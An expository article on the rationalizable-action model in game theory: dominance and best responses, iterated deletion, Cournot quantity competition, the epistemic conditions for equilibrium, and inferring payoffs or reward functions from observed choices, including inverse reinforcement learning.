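# Choosing among undominated actions: the rationalizable-action model and what it reveals about preferences

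## Dominated actions, best responses and inference about preferences

The rationalizable-action model predicts choices in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people or organisations do. It assumes only that agents avoid any action that is worse for them than another whatever the others do, and that they expect the others to do the same. If several actions remain, an agent may take any of them. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (Bernheim, 1984) introduced the idea, and David Pearce independently published it the same year. Bernheim and Pearce both wanted to find out what follows from rationality alone, without the stronger assumption that agents' choices form an equilibrium.

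Game theorists mostly predict what agents will do from what they want. Economists who estimate firms' costs from market data reason in the opposite direction, as do computer scientists who infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ask whether someone who sees only how agents act can infer what they want, and note that earlier work often assumed equilibrium play. Dropping that assumption makes the inference safer but weaker.

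### A game with three actions

A game consists of a set of agents, a list of actions for each agent, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. Payoffs are scaled so that an agent facing uncertainty prefers the action with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. In the game below, one agent chooses A, B or C while an opponent simultaneously chooses L or R. The table shows only the first agent's payoffs.

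| Agent's action | Opponent plays L | Opponent plays R |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 3 |

Since the agent cannot see the opponent's choice, it has to act on a belief, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the opponent's possible choices. Here the belief is given by the probability *p* that the opponent plays R. The expected payoff is 3(1 − *p*) for A, 2 for B and 3*p* for C. A is therefore best when *p* is below 1/3, B when *p* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C when *p* is above 2/3. A and B tie at 1/3, and B and C tie at 2/3.

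A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff given some belief, so all three actions qualify. Unlike the other two, B has the highest payoff against neither L nor R, so an agent picks it only when unsure which it will face.

Now suppose B yields 1 in both columns instead of 2. The better of A and C always has an expected payoff of at least 1.5, so B is no longer a best response to any belief. We can also rule out B without mentioning beliefs. An agent who tosses a fair coin and plays A on heads and C on tails gets 1.5 on average against either L or R, which is more than B yields. An action is strictly dominated when some other action, or random mixture of actions, yields a higher expected payoff whatever the others do, and undominated otherwise. The mixture is needed here because A alone does worse than B against R, and C alone does worse than B against L. Battigalli, Catonini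 and De Vito (2025), in *Game Theory*, take the view that agents who maximise expected payoff never randomise, since some single action always does at least as well. They use mixtures only to work out which actions a rational agent could choose.

An action weakly dominates another if its payoff is at least as high in every case and higher in at least one, which is a weaker requirement than strict dominance. If a fourth action D has a payoff of 3 against L and −1 against R, then A weakly dominates D. Yet an agent who is certain of L gets 3 from either action, so D is a best response to that one belief and counts as undominated. Bernheim was uneasy about such cases and discusses a game in which two people each name a positive integer and the lower number wins. The only sensible choice is 1, yet his criterion admits every positive integer. He still saw nothing strictly irrational in a weakly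 dominated choice by someone literally certain that the opponent will not do certain things, but he found that certainty implausible. In finite games, an action is not weakly dominated if and only if it is a best response to a belief that gives every combination of the others' actions a positive probability.

### Why the two tests agree

Dominance and best response gave the same result for B because, in any finite game, an action is undominated exactly when it is a best response to some belief. Battigalli and colleagues credit this equivalence to Abraham Wald and to Pearce.

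One direction of the theorem follows from averaging. If a mixture pays more than B in every column, it also pays more on any weighted average of the columns, so B is not a best response to any belief. The other direction is harder to prove. If an action is not a best response to any belief, then for each belief some other action does better, but which one may depend on the belief. When B pays 1, for example, A does better at *p* = 0.2 and C does better at *p* = 0.8. The theorem guarantees that a single mixture does better in every column.

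We can plot each action as a point, with its payoff against L on the horizontal axis and its payoff against R on the vertical. A is at (3, 0) and C is at (0, 3), and their mixtures fill the straight line between them, where the coordinates add up to 3. B, at (2, 2), lies beyond that line, so we can draw another line through B that leaves A, C and all their mixtures on its lower side. The slope of this line gives a belief under which B is best. For example, the line whose coordinates add up to 4 corresponds to equal odds on L and R. If B were at (1, 1) instead, the coin-toss point (1.5, 1.5) would lie above it and to its right, so no such line would exist. For larger games, Battigalli and colleagues use Farkas' lemma, a theorem of linear algebra by which exactly one of two systems of inequalities has a solution. A solution to the first system is a belief under which the action is best, and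 a solution to the second gives a mixture that dominates it.

In *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025), the opponent is Nature, which chooses the state of the world, so the theorem also applies to someone deciding alone under uncertainty.

With three or more players, a belief covers combinations of the others' actions, and the theorem holds only if beliefs may treat those actions as correlated. Dean's *Homework 1* gives a game that shows why. One player chooses U or D, another chooses L or R, and a third has four actions. One bet pays 10 if the others play U and L, and a second bet pays 10 if they play D and R. A safe action always pays 4. A hedge pays *x* if either of those two combinations comes up. Let *x* be 6. If the third player thinks the others will play either U and L or D and R, with even odds, the hedge has an expected payoff of 6, compared with 5 for each bet and 4 for the safe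 action. The hedge is the best response to that belief, so it is undominated.

But suppose the third player must treat the others' choices as independent. The hedge does at least as well as the safe action only if the two combinations have a total probability of at least 2/3. It does at least as well as both bets only if neither combination accounts for more than 3/5 of that total. When the choices are independent and the split is that even, the total is at most just over 1/2, so the hedge is not a best response to any independent belief.

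Bernheim's original definition excluded correlated beliefs, reasoning that separate agents' choices cannot affect each other. In *Rationalizability and correlated equilibria*, Brandenburger and Dekel consider this restriction suitable for players in separate laboratory rooms, but prefer correlated beliefs when players can coordinate through signals not included in the game. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two players. For an observer who does not know what signals the agents share, allowing correlation is the cautious choice because it rules out fewer actions.

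### Expecting others to avoid dominated actions

So far the agent could believe anything about the opponent, but the model also assumes that agents expect one another to avoid dominated actions. The rationalizable actions are those that survive repeated deletion, which removes every player's strictly dominated actions, then any actions that are strictly dominated in the smaller game, and so on until no strictly dominated actions remain. In a finite game, this process ends after finitely many rounds and leaves every player at least one action.

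If the opponent's payoffs in the table make L better than R whatever the agent does, the first round deletes R. Against L alone, A yields 3, B yields 2 and C yields 0, so the second round deletes B and C. Stopping after *k* rounds gives level-*k* rationality, where *k* = 1 means only that the agent best-responds to some belief. B is consistent with level 1 but not level 2. An observer who sees the agent choose B has to conclude that the payoffs differ from those supposed, or that the agent does not trust the opponent to avoid a dominated action.

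The sources disagree on a detail of the procedure. Bernheim wrote in a footnote that with more than two players the order of deletion affects the result. Battigalli and colleagues prove that for strict dominance in finite games it does not. (For weak dominance it can.)

The deletion process often stops early. Battigalli and colleagues describe Rowena and Colin, who choose separately among a Bach, a Stravinsky and a Chopin concert. Colin hates Chopin, which gives him 0 whatever Rowena does, less than either alternative. Once that option is deleted, Rowena would be alone at the Chopin concert and get a certain payoff of 1. Choosing Bach or Stravinsky with equal probability gives her an average of 2 if Colin picks Bach and 1.5 if he picks Stravinsky, so Chopin is dominated for her and is deleted too. No other action can be deleted, so all four combinations of Bach and Stravinsky remain, including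 the two in which they attend different concerts.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies (actions or random mixtures of them) in which each player best-responds to what the others actually do. Both players going to Bach is an equilibrium, and so is both going to Stravinsky. As Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) put it in *Rationalizability and Iterated Elimination of Dominated Actions*, equilibrium adds the requirement that beliefs be correct, which is more plausible in some settings than in others. When Rowena went to Bach and Colin went to Stravinsky, each made a sensible choice based on a mistaken guess about where the other would go.

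Correlated equilibrium is a wider notion. A mediator draws a combination of actions, with probabilities the players know, and privately tells each player only their own action. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying, given what their recommendation reveals about the others. In an example from Battigalli and colleagues, two players each choose *a* or *b*. Both get 6 if both play *a*, and both get 0 if both play *b*. If they differ, the one playing *b* gets 7 and the other gets 2. The mediator never tells both to play *b*, and draws each of the other three combinations with probability one third. A player told *a* thinks the other is equally likely to have been told *a* or *b*, so obeying gives 4 on average and switching gives 3.5. A player told *b* knows the other was told *a*, so obeying gives 7 and switching gives 6.

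Every action played in a Nash or correlated equilibrium is rationalizable. If an observer assumes only rationalizability, their conclusions therefore still hold when the agents are in equilibrium, though assuming equilibrium might have led to stronger conclusions.

With one agent and no uncertainty, the table has a single column, and an action is dominated if another has a higher payoff. The undominated actions are therefore the ones with the highest payoff. For example, an agent who knows that L will occur plays A. Zhang and colleagues call this case the optimal action model.

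### From actions back to payoffs

Suppose an observer knows the payoffs from A and C, and knows that B yields the same amount *b* in both columns, but doesn't know *b* or the agent's belief. If the agent plays B, the observer can rule out only values of *b* below 1.5, at which the coin toss between A and C would dominate B. If the agent later plays A with payoffs unchanged, the observer can also rule out values above 3, at which B would dominate A. The two choices together place *b* between 1.5 and 3, and further choices of A, B or C would not narrow this range. Econometricians call such a range an identified set, which contains all the preferences consistent with the data and the assumptions. When the set has a single member, the preferences are point-identified.

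An equilibrium assumption would make this inference much more precise. Suppose the opponent plays R a third of the time, in no pattern the agent can foresee. In equilibrium, the agent's belief matches that frequency, which the observer can measure. A then has an expected payoff of 2. If the agent is willing to play both A and B against this opponent, B must also have an expected payoff of 2, which narrows the range to a single value. All the extra precision comes from assuming that the agent's belief is correct.

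An observer who knows none of the payoffs can infer much less from choices. An observed action rules out only the payoffs under which it would be dominated, so it never rules out constant payoffs. For example, if A, B and C all have the same payoff in both columns, such as 0, no action is dominated and every possible record of choices fits. The same problem arises for a single agent's policy, because a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any policy.

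Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, proves that if the analyst knows neither payoffs nor beliefs, any sequence of actions fits some agent who maximises expected payoff and is not indifferent to everything. In that case, excluding constant payoffs does not make expected-payoff maximisation testable. In his example, an agent either carries an umbrella or leaves it at home, and each day is sunny or rainy. The payoff is 1 for carrying the umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home in the sun, and 0 otherwise. Whatever the actual weather, every choice in any sequence maximises expected payoff if the agent believed the probability of sun was 3/4 on each day it left the umbrella at home and 1/4 on each day it carried it.

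Zambrano also considers what would restore some empirical content. If the analyst knows that the agent regards the order of sunny and rainy days as uninformative, and that its initial belief was spread over all possible frequencies of rain, then the agent's beliefs must move toward a stable forecast with experience, and fixed payoffs can no longer explain every sequence. The first condition is not enough by itself, so the analyst needs fairly detailed knowledge of how the agent learns.

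Even an observer who knows the money payoffs may not know how the agent values them. Suppose the table is in dollars, B pays a sure dollar, and the agent plays B. B would be dominated for an agent who cares only about average winnings. But let the payoff from *x* dollars be *x* to the power 1/θ, where a higher θ means more aversion to risk. The coin toss between A and C is then worth half of 3 to the power 1/θ, which is no better than the sure dollar once θ reaches about 1.58. This example is from Battigalli and colleagues, with the stakes multiplied by three. They prove that more risk aversion never shrinks the set of undominated actions. So if the observer assumes that the agent avoids dominated actions, playing B is evidence about the agent's attitude to risk, and the identified set is every θ of about 1.58 or more.

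### Ties, beliefs and equivalent payoffs

Two different explanations fit the same record of an agent playing A on some days and B on others. The agent may believe *p* = 1/3 throughout, so that both actions have an expected payoff of 2. Its choice then depends on its tie-breaking rule, meaning how it chooses among actions that are equally good for it. This rule is arbitrary when the observer assumes nothing about it. Alternatively, the agent's belief may change from 0.2 on the days it plays A to 0.5 on the days it plays B, so that it has a definite preference every time.

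Adding a bonus of 0.1 to A's payoff in both columns separates the two cases. The indifferent agent then plays A every day, but the agent with a belief of 0.5 keeps playing B until the bonus reaches 0.5. Any small bonus breaks a tie, and an analyst can often argue that exact ties are rare. Variety that comes from beliefs is more robust, since only a bonus above 3, the amount by which A falls short of C when the opponent plays R, would guarantee that the agent plays A whatever it believes.

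Some differences in payoffs never affect the agent's choices, whatever the agent believes. For example, adding 5 to every payoff in the L column gives A, B and C payoffs of 8, 7 and 5 there. Under any given belief, this raises all three expected payoffs by the same amount, so the best response does not change. Payoffs that differ only by amounts the agent's own action cannot change are strategically equivalent. Someone who observes only the agent's choices cannot learn the scale of the payoffs either, since multiplying the whole table by ten changes no choice. In such settings, the definition of strategic equivalence also allows for a positive scale factor.

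None of this affects predictions of what the agent will do, but it matters a great deal for judging what is good for the agent. In the original table, the agent can get 3 whichever column comes up. After the change, it badly wants the opponent to play L, but its behaviour does not reveal this. Constant payoffs are a separate problem. They are not strategically equivalent to the table, since they imply different behaviour under some beliefs, and they remain possible only because the observer has not seen the agent in a situation that would rule them out.

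### Watching and intervening

A principal, an observer who can also change the agents' situation, for example by paying them, can overcome that last difficulty. Zambrano cites Larry Epstein's point that an analyst can refute expected-payoff maximisation only by seeing choices from at least two different sets of options while the agent's belief stays the same. A principal can create these conditions, while a passive observer has to wait for them to occur.

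Suppose now that the principal knows none of the payoffs in the table. The principal promises the opponent a payment for playing L that is large enough to make R a dominated action, so the opponent plays L. The agent expects the opponent to avoid dominated actions and therefore believes the opponent will play L, which leaves only that column to consider. Without further payments, the agent plays A. The principal then raises a payment for B until the agent switches, which happens at 1, and does the same for C, where the switch happens at 3. Repeating this with the opponent held at R gives the payoff gaps in the other column. This is the core of Zhang and colleagues' method. It depends on the second round of removal, because without it the principal would learn nothing about the agent's beliefs by paying the opponent.

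The payments also solve the passive observer's problems, except for strategic equivalence. An agent with constant payoffs would switch at the smallest bonus, so the principal can distinguish it from the agent in the table. Ties arise only at the exact switching point, where an arbitrary choice misleads the principal by no more than the size of the last step in the payment. The principal can also determine the scale of the payoffs, because the payments are in known units and add to the payoffs. But the principal still can't learn the amount added to a whole column, because no payment for the agent's own action can make that amount affect the agent's choice.

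## Quantity competition: where rationalizable and equilibrium predictions agree and differ

In the standard model of quantity competition, which goes back to Cournot in 1838, several firms make the same product. Each decides how much to produce before knowing what the others have chosen, and total output determines the price. Bernheim used this game to compare his criterion, rationalizability, with Nash equilibrium. With two firms, both allow only one quantity for each firm. With three or more, equilibrium still allows only one, but rationalizability allows anything from zero up to what a monopolist would produce.

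Suppose the price is 1 − *Q*, where *Q* is the total quantity, and each unit costs every firm *c* < 1. A firm that produces *q* and expects its rivals to produce *E* in total has an expected profit of *q*(1 − *c* − *E* − *q*). Its best response is therefore *q* = (1 − *c* − *E*)/2, or zero if *E* is above 1 − *c*. This choice depends only on the average of the firm's belief about its rivals' total output.

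### Two firms

Let *c* be 0.4. A firm that expects its rival to produce nothing produces the monopoly quantity, (1 − *c*)/2 = 0.3. This quantity strictly dominates any larger one, because a firm that produces *x* more earns *x*² + *xE* less, and this difference is positive whatever the rival does.

The first round of deletion therefore removes every quantity above 0.3. A firm that expects its rival to produce at most 0.3 produces at least (0.6 − 0.3)/2, so the second round removes everything below 0.15. If both firms produce at least 0.15, neither wants to produce more than 0.225, and so on.

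| Rounds of deletion | Surviving quantities, as multiples of 1 − *c* | Surviving quantities when *c* = 0.4 | Costs consistent with *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 0.3 | at most 0.6 |
| 2 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 0.15 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 3 | 1/4 to 3/8 | 0.15 to 0.225 | 0.2 to 0.467 |
| 4 | 5/16 to 3/8 | 0.1875 to 0.225 | 0.36 to 0.467 |
| 5 | 5/16 to 11/32 | 0.1875 to 0.206 | 0.36 to 0.418 |
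| unlimited | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Each round halves the interval, because a firm cuts its output by half a unit for every extra unit it expects from its rival. No finite number of rounds leaves a single quantity, but every quantity other than (1 − *c*)/3 eventually disappears. The remaining quantity is also the Nash quantity, because it is the best response to itself.

The last column of the table shows what an observer who sees a firm produce 0.2 can infer about its cost. If the observer assumes only that the firm best-responds to some belief, any cost up to 0.6 is possible. Each further round of mutual confidence narrows the range, and with unlimited rounds the cost must be 0.4, as under Nash equilibrium. The agreement between the two assumptions therefore depends on firms reasoning through many rounds, and experiments are needed to determine how many rounds people actually perform.

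### Three firms

With three firms, the first round again removes every quantity above 0.3. But each firm now has two rivals, which together could produce any total from 0 to 0.6. Its best response is 0.3 if it expects a total of 0, and 0 if it expects a total of 0.6. Every quantity between 0 and 0.3 is a best response to some total in that range, so the second round removes nothing. With more than three firms, deletion also stops after the first round.

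In Nash equilibrium each of the three firms produces (1 − *c*)/4, or 0.15, and earns a profit of 0.0225. But all three could rationally produce 0.3. The price would then be 0.1, well below the unit cost of 0.4, and each firm would lose 0.09. Each would have chosen 0.3 because it expected both rivals to produce nothing, and producing nothing is sensible for a firm that expects both its rivals to produce 0.3. This chain of beliefs can go on forever without any firm expecting another to behave irrationally. Bernheim concedes that such extreme quantities rest on extreme and perhaps improbable conjectures.

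The difference arises because each firm responds to its rivals' total output. If each rival's quantity can vary over an interval of a given width, the total from two rivals varies over twice that width. The firm's best response halves this range, which returns it to the interval it started with, so three firms with a constant unit cost are the borderline case. If marginal cost instead rises with output, as *c* + *dq*, the best response becomes (1 − *c* − *E*)/(2 + *d*), and with three firms each further round multiplies the width by 2/(2 + *d*). Any positive *d* then narrows the interval to the Nash quantity for three firms, while four firms need a *d* above 1. An observer therefore cannot tell from the number of firms alone whether rationalizability will give a precise prediction.

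Now suppose the observer sees each of three firms produce 0.2 at a constant unit cost *c*. Rearranging the best response gives *c* = 1 − 2*q* − *E*, which here is 0.6 − *E*, where *E* is the firm's forecast of its rivals' total output. The observer cannot see *E*. In Nash equilibrium the forecast is correct, so *E* is 0.4, the amount the two rivals produce, and *c* is 0.2. Under rationalizability the observer knows only that *E* is not negative, so *c* is at most 0.6. If costs cannot be negative, the identified set for *c* runs from 0 to 0.6.

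Under rationalizability, more data help only if they include a larger quantity than any already observed. For example, if one of the firms later produces 0.3 at the same cost, the upper limit on *c* falls to 0.4. Under Nash equilibrium, firms with the same cost must all produce the same amount, so unequal quantities would mean that some assumption is wrong. An observer who could learn the firms' forecasts, perhaps from internal documents, could calculate *c* without assuming equilibrium.

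### What would make beliefs correct

With two firms, confidence in each other's rationality leads the firms to forecast correctly. Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, show why such confidence is not enough in general. They describe each player by its beliefs about the others' actions, about their beliefs, and so on. A rational player who knows that everyone is rational chooses an action that survives two rounds of deletion, and each further level of knowledge adds a round. If rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, the action survives every round.

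Conversely, any action that survives every round is optimal under some beliefs consistent with common knowledge of rationality. An observer of the three-firm market therefore cannot narrow the prediction from "at most 0.6" to 0.2 by assuming that the firms are cleverer or more confident in each other's cleverness.

One way to justify equilibrium is to assume that the players share a theory of the game. Tan and Werlang prove that if the theory predicts a single action for each player, and both the theory and the players' rationality are common knowledge, the prediction must be a Nash equilibrium. A few levels of knowledge are enough for this result. They think it also exposes a weakness of equilibrium, since the players have to know what everyone will do before anyone acts.

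Another way is to assume that the players know each other's beliefs. With two players and common knowledge of rationality, those beliefs form a Nash equilibrium, where each player's mixed strategy represents the other's uncertainty about what that player will do. This can fail with three players. In Tan and Werlang's counterexample, one player thinks a second will choose "up" with probability 1/3, while a third puts the probability at 2/3. The first and third players know they disagree, and everyone is rational, but no single strategy for the second player fits both beliefs.

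Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, assume less for two players. They assume only that both are rational and that each knows the other's payoffs, rationality and beliefs about actions. For three or more players, they assume a common prior and common knowledge of the beliefs about actions. A common prior means that the players start with the same probabilities and later differ only because they have learned different things.

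In the three-firm market, a common prior does most of the work. Robert Aumann showed that a common prior and common knowledge of rationality lead to a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator's private recommendations are worth obeying. The only correlated equilibrium of this market is the Nash equilibrium. To see why, let *d* be the difference between a firm's recommended quantity and the Nash quantity, and let *D* be the sum of the three firms' differences. Obeying is optimal only if *d* + *D* averages zero given the firm's recommendation. Multiply this by *d*, average over all the mediator's draws and add up the three firms. The result is that the average of *D*² plus the three values of *d*² is zero. Squares cannot be negative, so every difference is zero. (A firm told to produce nothing may expect a positive *d* + *D*, but its *d* is negative, so the conclusion is the same.)

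An observer who accepts the common prior can therefore infer a cost of 0.2. But *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) describes the assumption as controversial, and dropping it removes the gain. Brandenburger and Dekel proved in 1987 that without a common prior, rationalizable and equilibrium outcomes coincide. *Rationalization and Incomplete Information* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2003) extends the result to games in which players have private information about payoffs. It uses Bayesian equilibrium, in which a player's "type" stands for its information and beliefs, and everyone correctly understands how each type behaves.

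In the three-firm market with a cost of 0.4, suppose each firm is either an optimist, which is certain that both rivals are pessimists, or a pessimist, which is certain that both rivals are optimists. Optimists produce 0.3 and pessimists produce nothing. Each type best-responds to its belief and is right about how the other type behaves, so this is a Bayesian equilibrium. If all three firms are optimists, they all produce 0.3 and lose money. Someone who assumes Bayesian equilibrium but nothing about the firms' information can therefore again conclude only that the cost is at most 0.6.

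### When the observer does not know the utilities

So far, we have assumed the observer knows that firms maximise expected profit. Ledyard (1986), in *The Scope of the Hypothesis of Bayesian Equilibrium*, asks which behaviour could be an equilibrium of some game and answers "almost anything". He considers games with private information in which every combination of types has positive probability. For any undominated strategies in such a game, he proves that we can transform each player's utility function, without changing how the player ranks outcomes, so that those strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium.

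Such a transformation changes a player's attitude to risk. Suppose a firm has one rival, which produces nothing half the time and 0.3 the other half, depending on circumstances that only the rival can see. The firm knows these frequencies, so its belief is correct, and it produces 0.2. *E* is 0.15, so if the firm maximises expected profit, its cost must be 0.45. But a firm that is very afraid of low profits produces close to the best response to 0.3, while one that cares mostly about high profits produces close to the monopoly quantity. If utility can be any increasing function of profit, a quantity of 0.2 is consistent with any cost between 0.3 and 0.6, even if the observer knows the firm's beliefs exactly.

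Ledyard's theorem gives a reason not to treat a good fit as evidence for equilibrium when the analyst was free to choose the utilities. It matters less when other evidence limits that choice. An observer who assumes that firms maximise expected profit can still calculate a cost of 0.45. The theorem also relies on uncertainty. If the firm knew exactly what its rival would produce, every increasing utility function would lead to the same choice, so the earlier calculations for firms with correct and certain forecasts would still hold. And a utility function chosen to fit one game may not fit the firm's behaviour in the next.

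### When the observer does not quite know the beliefs

Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, raise a different problem, which remains even if the observer knows the payoffs. In one of their examples, two players each decide whether to attack. Staying out yields 0. Attacking yields θ if the other player also attacks and θ − 1 if not. When θ is 0.4 and this is common knowledge, both actions are rationalizable, and it is an equilibrium for both players to attack or for both to stay out.

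Now suppose, as in Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game, that θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, and only the first player learns which. If it is 0.4, the first player's computer sends a message, the second player's computer confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with probability 1/2, which ends the exchange. If θ is −0.4, the first player stays out. If the second player receives nothing, they think θ is −0.4 with probability 2/3, so they stay out too. If the first player's computer sent a message and got no reply, the first player knows that θ is 0.4 but thinks that, with probability 2/3, the second player received nothing and will stay out. Attacking therefore has an expected payoff of at most 2/3 × (−0.6) + 1/3 × 0.4, or about −0.27. The same calculation applies at every later step in the chain, so neither player attacks, however many messages arrive.

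If we replace −0.4 with 1.2, a value at which attacking is dominant, a parallel argument shows that both players always attack. After a hundred messages, the players' beliefs in the two stories are almost impossible to tell apart, since in both they know that θ is 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels. Yet the only rationalizable action is to attack in this story and not to attack in the original one.

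Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this happens in every game with finitely many players and actions, provided that each action is strictly dominant under some of the possible payoffs. If an action is rationalizable given some beliefs in a model with finitely many types, then there are other beliefs, arbitrarily similar up to any chosen level, that make it the only rationalizable action. The equilibrium predictions that still hold after such small changes are exactly those that rationalizability already gives.

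Analysts use selection rules to choose among equilibria. A well-known rule for the attack game predicts an attack when θ is above 1/2 and none when it is below. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme justified it by showing that players who see θ with a little noise behave this way. An observer who sees an attack and relies on the rule infers that θ is above 1/2, while one who assumes only rationalizability infers that θ is at least 0. The stronger inference is wrong in the second e-mail story, where players attack at θ = 0.4 and have no other rationalizable action.

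Behaviour can still be predictable under the theorem. *Generic Uniqueness of Rationalizable Actions* (Yildiz, 2004) shows that, under the same richness condition, beliefs that leave several rationalizable actions lie on the boundaries between regions of beliefs that leave only one. However detailed an observer's knowledge of the players' beliefs becomes, the observer can therefore never rule out that a little more detail would reveal a single possible action. Situations with several rationalizable actions may still be common, because the result describes which beliefs are close to each other, not how often they occur.

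How much it matters in practice depends on two assumptions. The first is richness, which Penta (2013) considers unnecessarily demanding in many settings. For example, an observer may well be confident that everyone in an auction knows that a losing bidder's payoff doesn't depend on who wins. The second is that the observer has no idea how the players' beliefs came about. In the e-mail game, exchanges of a hundred messages are extremely rare, so if the observer gives some probability to θ being common knowledge, evidence of many levels of shared knowledge points overwhelmingly to common knowledge, and the selection rule becomes useful again.

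*Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Weinstein and Yildiz 2006) analyzes two firms that have no costs and face a price of θ − *Q*, where *Q* is their total output and neither firm knows θ for certain. A firm's equilibrium output is half its estimate of θ, minus a quarter of what it thinks its rival's estimate is, plus an eighth of what it thinks its rival thinks its own estimate is, and so on. Each weight is half the size of the one before, so an observer who knows the first ten terms knows the output to within about a thousandth.

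Weinstein and Yildiz's *Sensitivity of Equilibrium Behavior to Higher-Order Beliefs in Nice Games* shows that with many firms, by contrast, an observer who also assumes a particular equilibrium still cannot rule out any output up to the monopoly quantity. This holds even if every firm is certain of the exact demand, certain that the others are certain, and so on up to any finite level, and it is common knowledge that demand lies within a tiny range. With a price of 1 − *Q* and a constant unit cost, four firms are enough, because a small error about the output of each of three rivals becomes an error one and a half times as large in the firm's response. With three firms the error stays the same size, and with two it halves.

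### Reasons to assume equilibrium anyway

Bernheim accepted that people often have good reasons to expect an equilibrium. If players talk beforehand and reach an agreement that nobody can enforce, each has a reason to keep it only if it is an equilibrium. Convention can also lead people to expect an equilibrium, as in Thomas Schelling's example of two people who have to meet in New York without having arranged where. Locals tend to go to Grand Central Station and tourists to the Empire State Building, but a local who has to meet a tourist has no obvious choice. Bernheim argued that these expectations come from psychology and circumstances, not from rationality. The quantity game has only one equilibrium, so firms that expect an equilibrium will expect the same one.

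Experience may also correct mistaken forecasts, but this depends largely on how firms learn. Suppose three firms with a cost of 0.4 begin by producing nothing, and each then best-responds to its rivals' previous quantities. They all alternate between 0.3 and 0 and never settle down. But if each best-responds to the average of its rivals' past quantities, they go from 0 to 0.3 to the Nash quantity of 0.15, and stay there.

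Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe a setting in which correct beliefs seem especially natural. Members of large populations meet at random to play the same game, and statistics on past play become public. Players whose beliefs match those statistics have no reason to revise them. The case for correct beliefs is weaker in a market with the same three firms every year. Firms that know they will meet again are playing a larger game, as Bernheim objected, and may restrain output now to influence their rivals later. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, argue that without a common prior, only quite restrictive assumptions justify Nash equilibrium as the end point of learning.

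An observer may still need equilibrium to answer practical questions. Suppose three firms each produce 0.2, so the price is 0.4, and two of them want to merge without any change in unit cost. Under Nash equilibrium, the observer can infer that the cost is 0.2 and predict that the two remaining firms will each produce about 0.267, raising the price to about 0.467. Under rationalizability, the observer can infer only that the cost is between 0 and 0.6. The model predicts precisely what two firms will do at any given cost, but over that range of costs the price after the merger could be anything from 0.333 to 0.733, so the observer cannot tell whether it will rise or fall.

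## Inferring a reward function from one agent's optimal behaviour

In the three-firm market, the observer could infer less because only the firms knew their forecasts. A single agent that knows how its actions affect the world has no rivals to forecast, so avoiding dominated actions means choosing an optimal one. But the same behaviour is usually optimal for many different sets of preferences, and how many depends partly on what the observer assumes about ties.

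Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning, since reinforcement learning is the reverse task of finding good behaviour for a given reward. They usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. The observer sees the policy and knows everything about the process except the reward function.

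Suppose a mouse is in a start box with a chamber on either side. Each minute it can wait, go left or go right, but once it enters a chamber it can't leave. Its reward per minute is *s* in the box, *l* in the left chamber and *r* in the right chamber. If γ is 0.9, being in the left chamber is worth *l* + 0.9*l* + 0.81*l* and so on, which adds up to 10*l*.

### The Ng–Russell condition

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, as it does for the mouse, a policy is optimal exactly when every alternative action satisfies

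(*P* − *A*)(*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0 in every state.

*R* lists the reward in each state, and *I* is the identity matrix. *P* contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and *A* contains the same probabilities under the alternative action. The product (*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R* gives the value of each state, which is the expected total discounted reward from following the policy from there. The condition requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high under the policy's action as under the alternative. The current reward does not appear in the condition because it is the same for every action.

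If the mouse goes left, the box is worth *s* + 9*l*, the left chamber 10*l* and the right chamber 10*r*. Comparing left with right gives 10*l* ≥ 10*r*, and comparing left with waiting gives 10*l* ≥ *s* + 9*l*. The observer learns only that *l* is at least as large as *r* and *s*.

The condition also shows why constant rewards fit any policy. If all rewards are zero, for example, every state is worth zero and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. More data of the same kind cannot rule out these rewards, because the observer already knows the whole policy.

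### Three assumptions about ties

The inequalities are weak, so they allow for a mouse that is indifferent and happens to go left. Suppose the observer puts the mouse in the box many times and records its first move. The table compares three assumptions. Under the first, the mouse takes any optimal action, possibly a different one each time. Under the second, it takes every optimal action with positive probability. Under the third, it takes the first optimal action on a known list: left, right, wait.

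| First moves observed | Arbitrary choice | Every optimal action | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | *l* ≥ *r*, *l* ≥ *s* | *l* > *r*, *l* > *s* | *l* ≥ *r*, *l* ≥ *s* |
| Always right | *r* ≥ *l*, *r* ≥ *s* | *r* > *l*, *r* > *s* | *r* > *l*, *r* ≥ *s* |
| Always wait | *s* ≥ *l*, *s* ≥ *r* | *s* > *l*, *s* > *r* | *s* > *l*, *s* > *r* |
| Left and right, never wait | *l* = *r* ≥ *s* | *l* = *r* > *s* | impossible |

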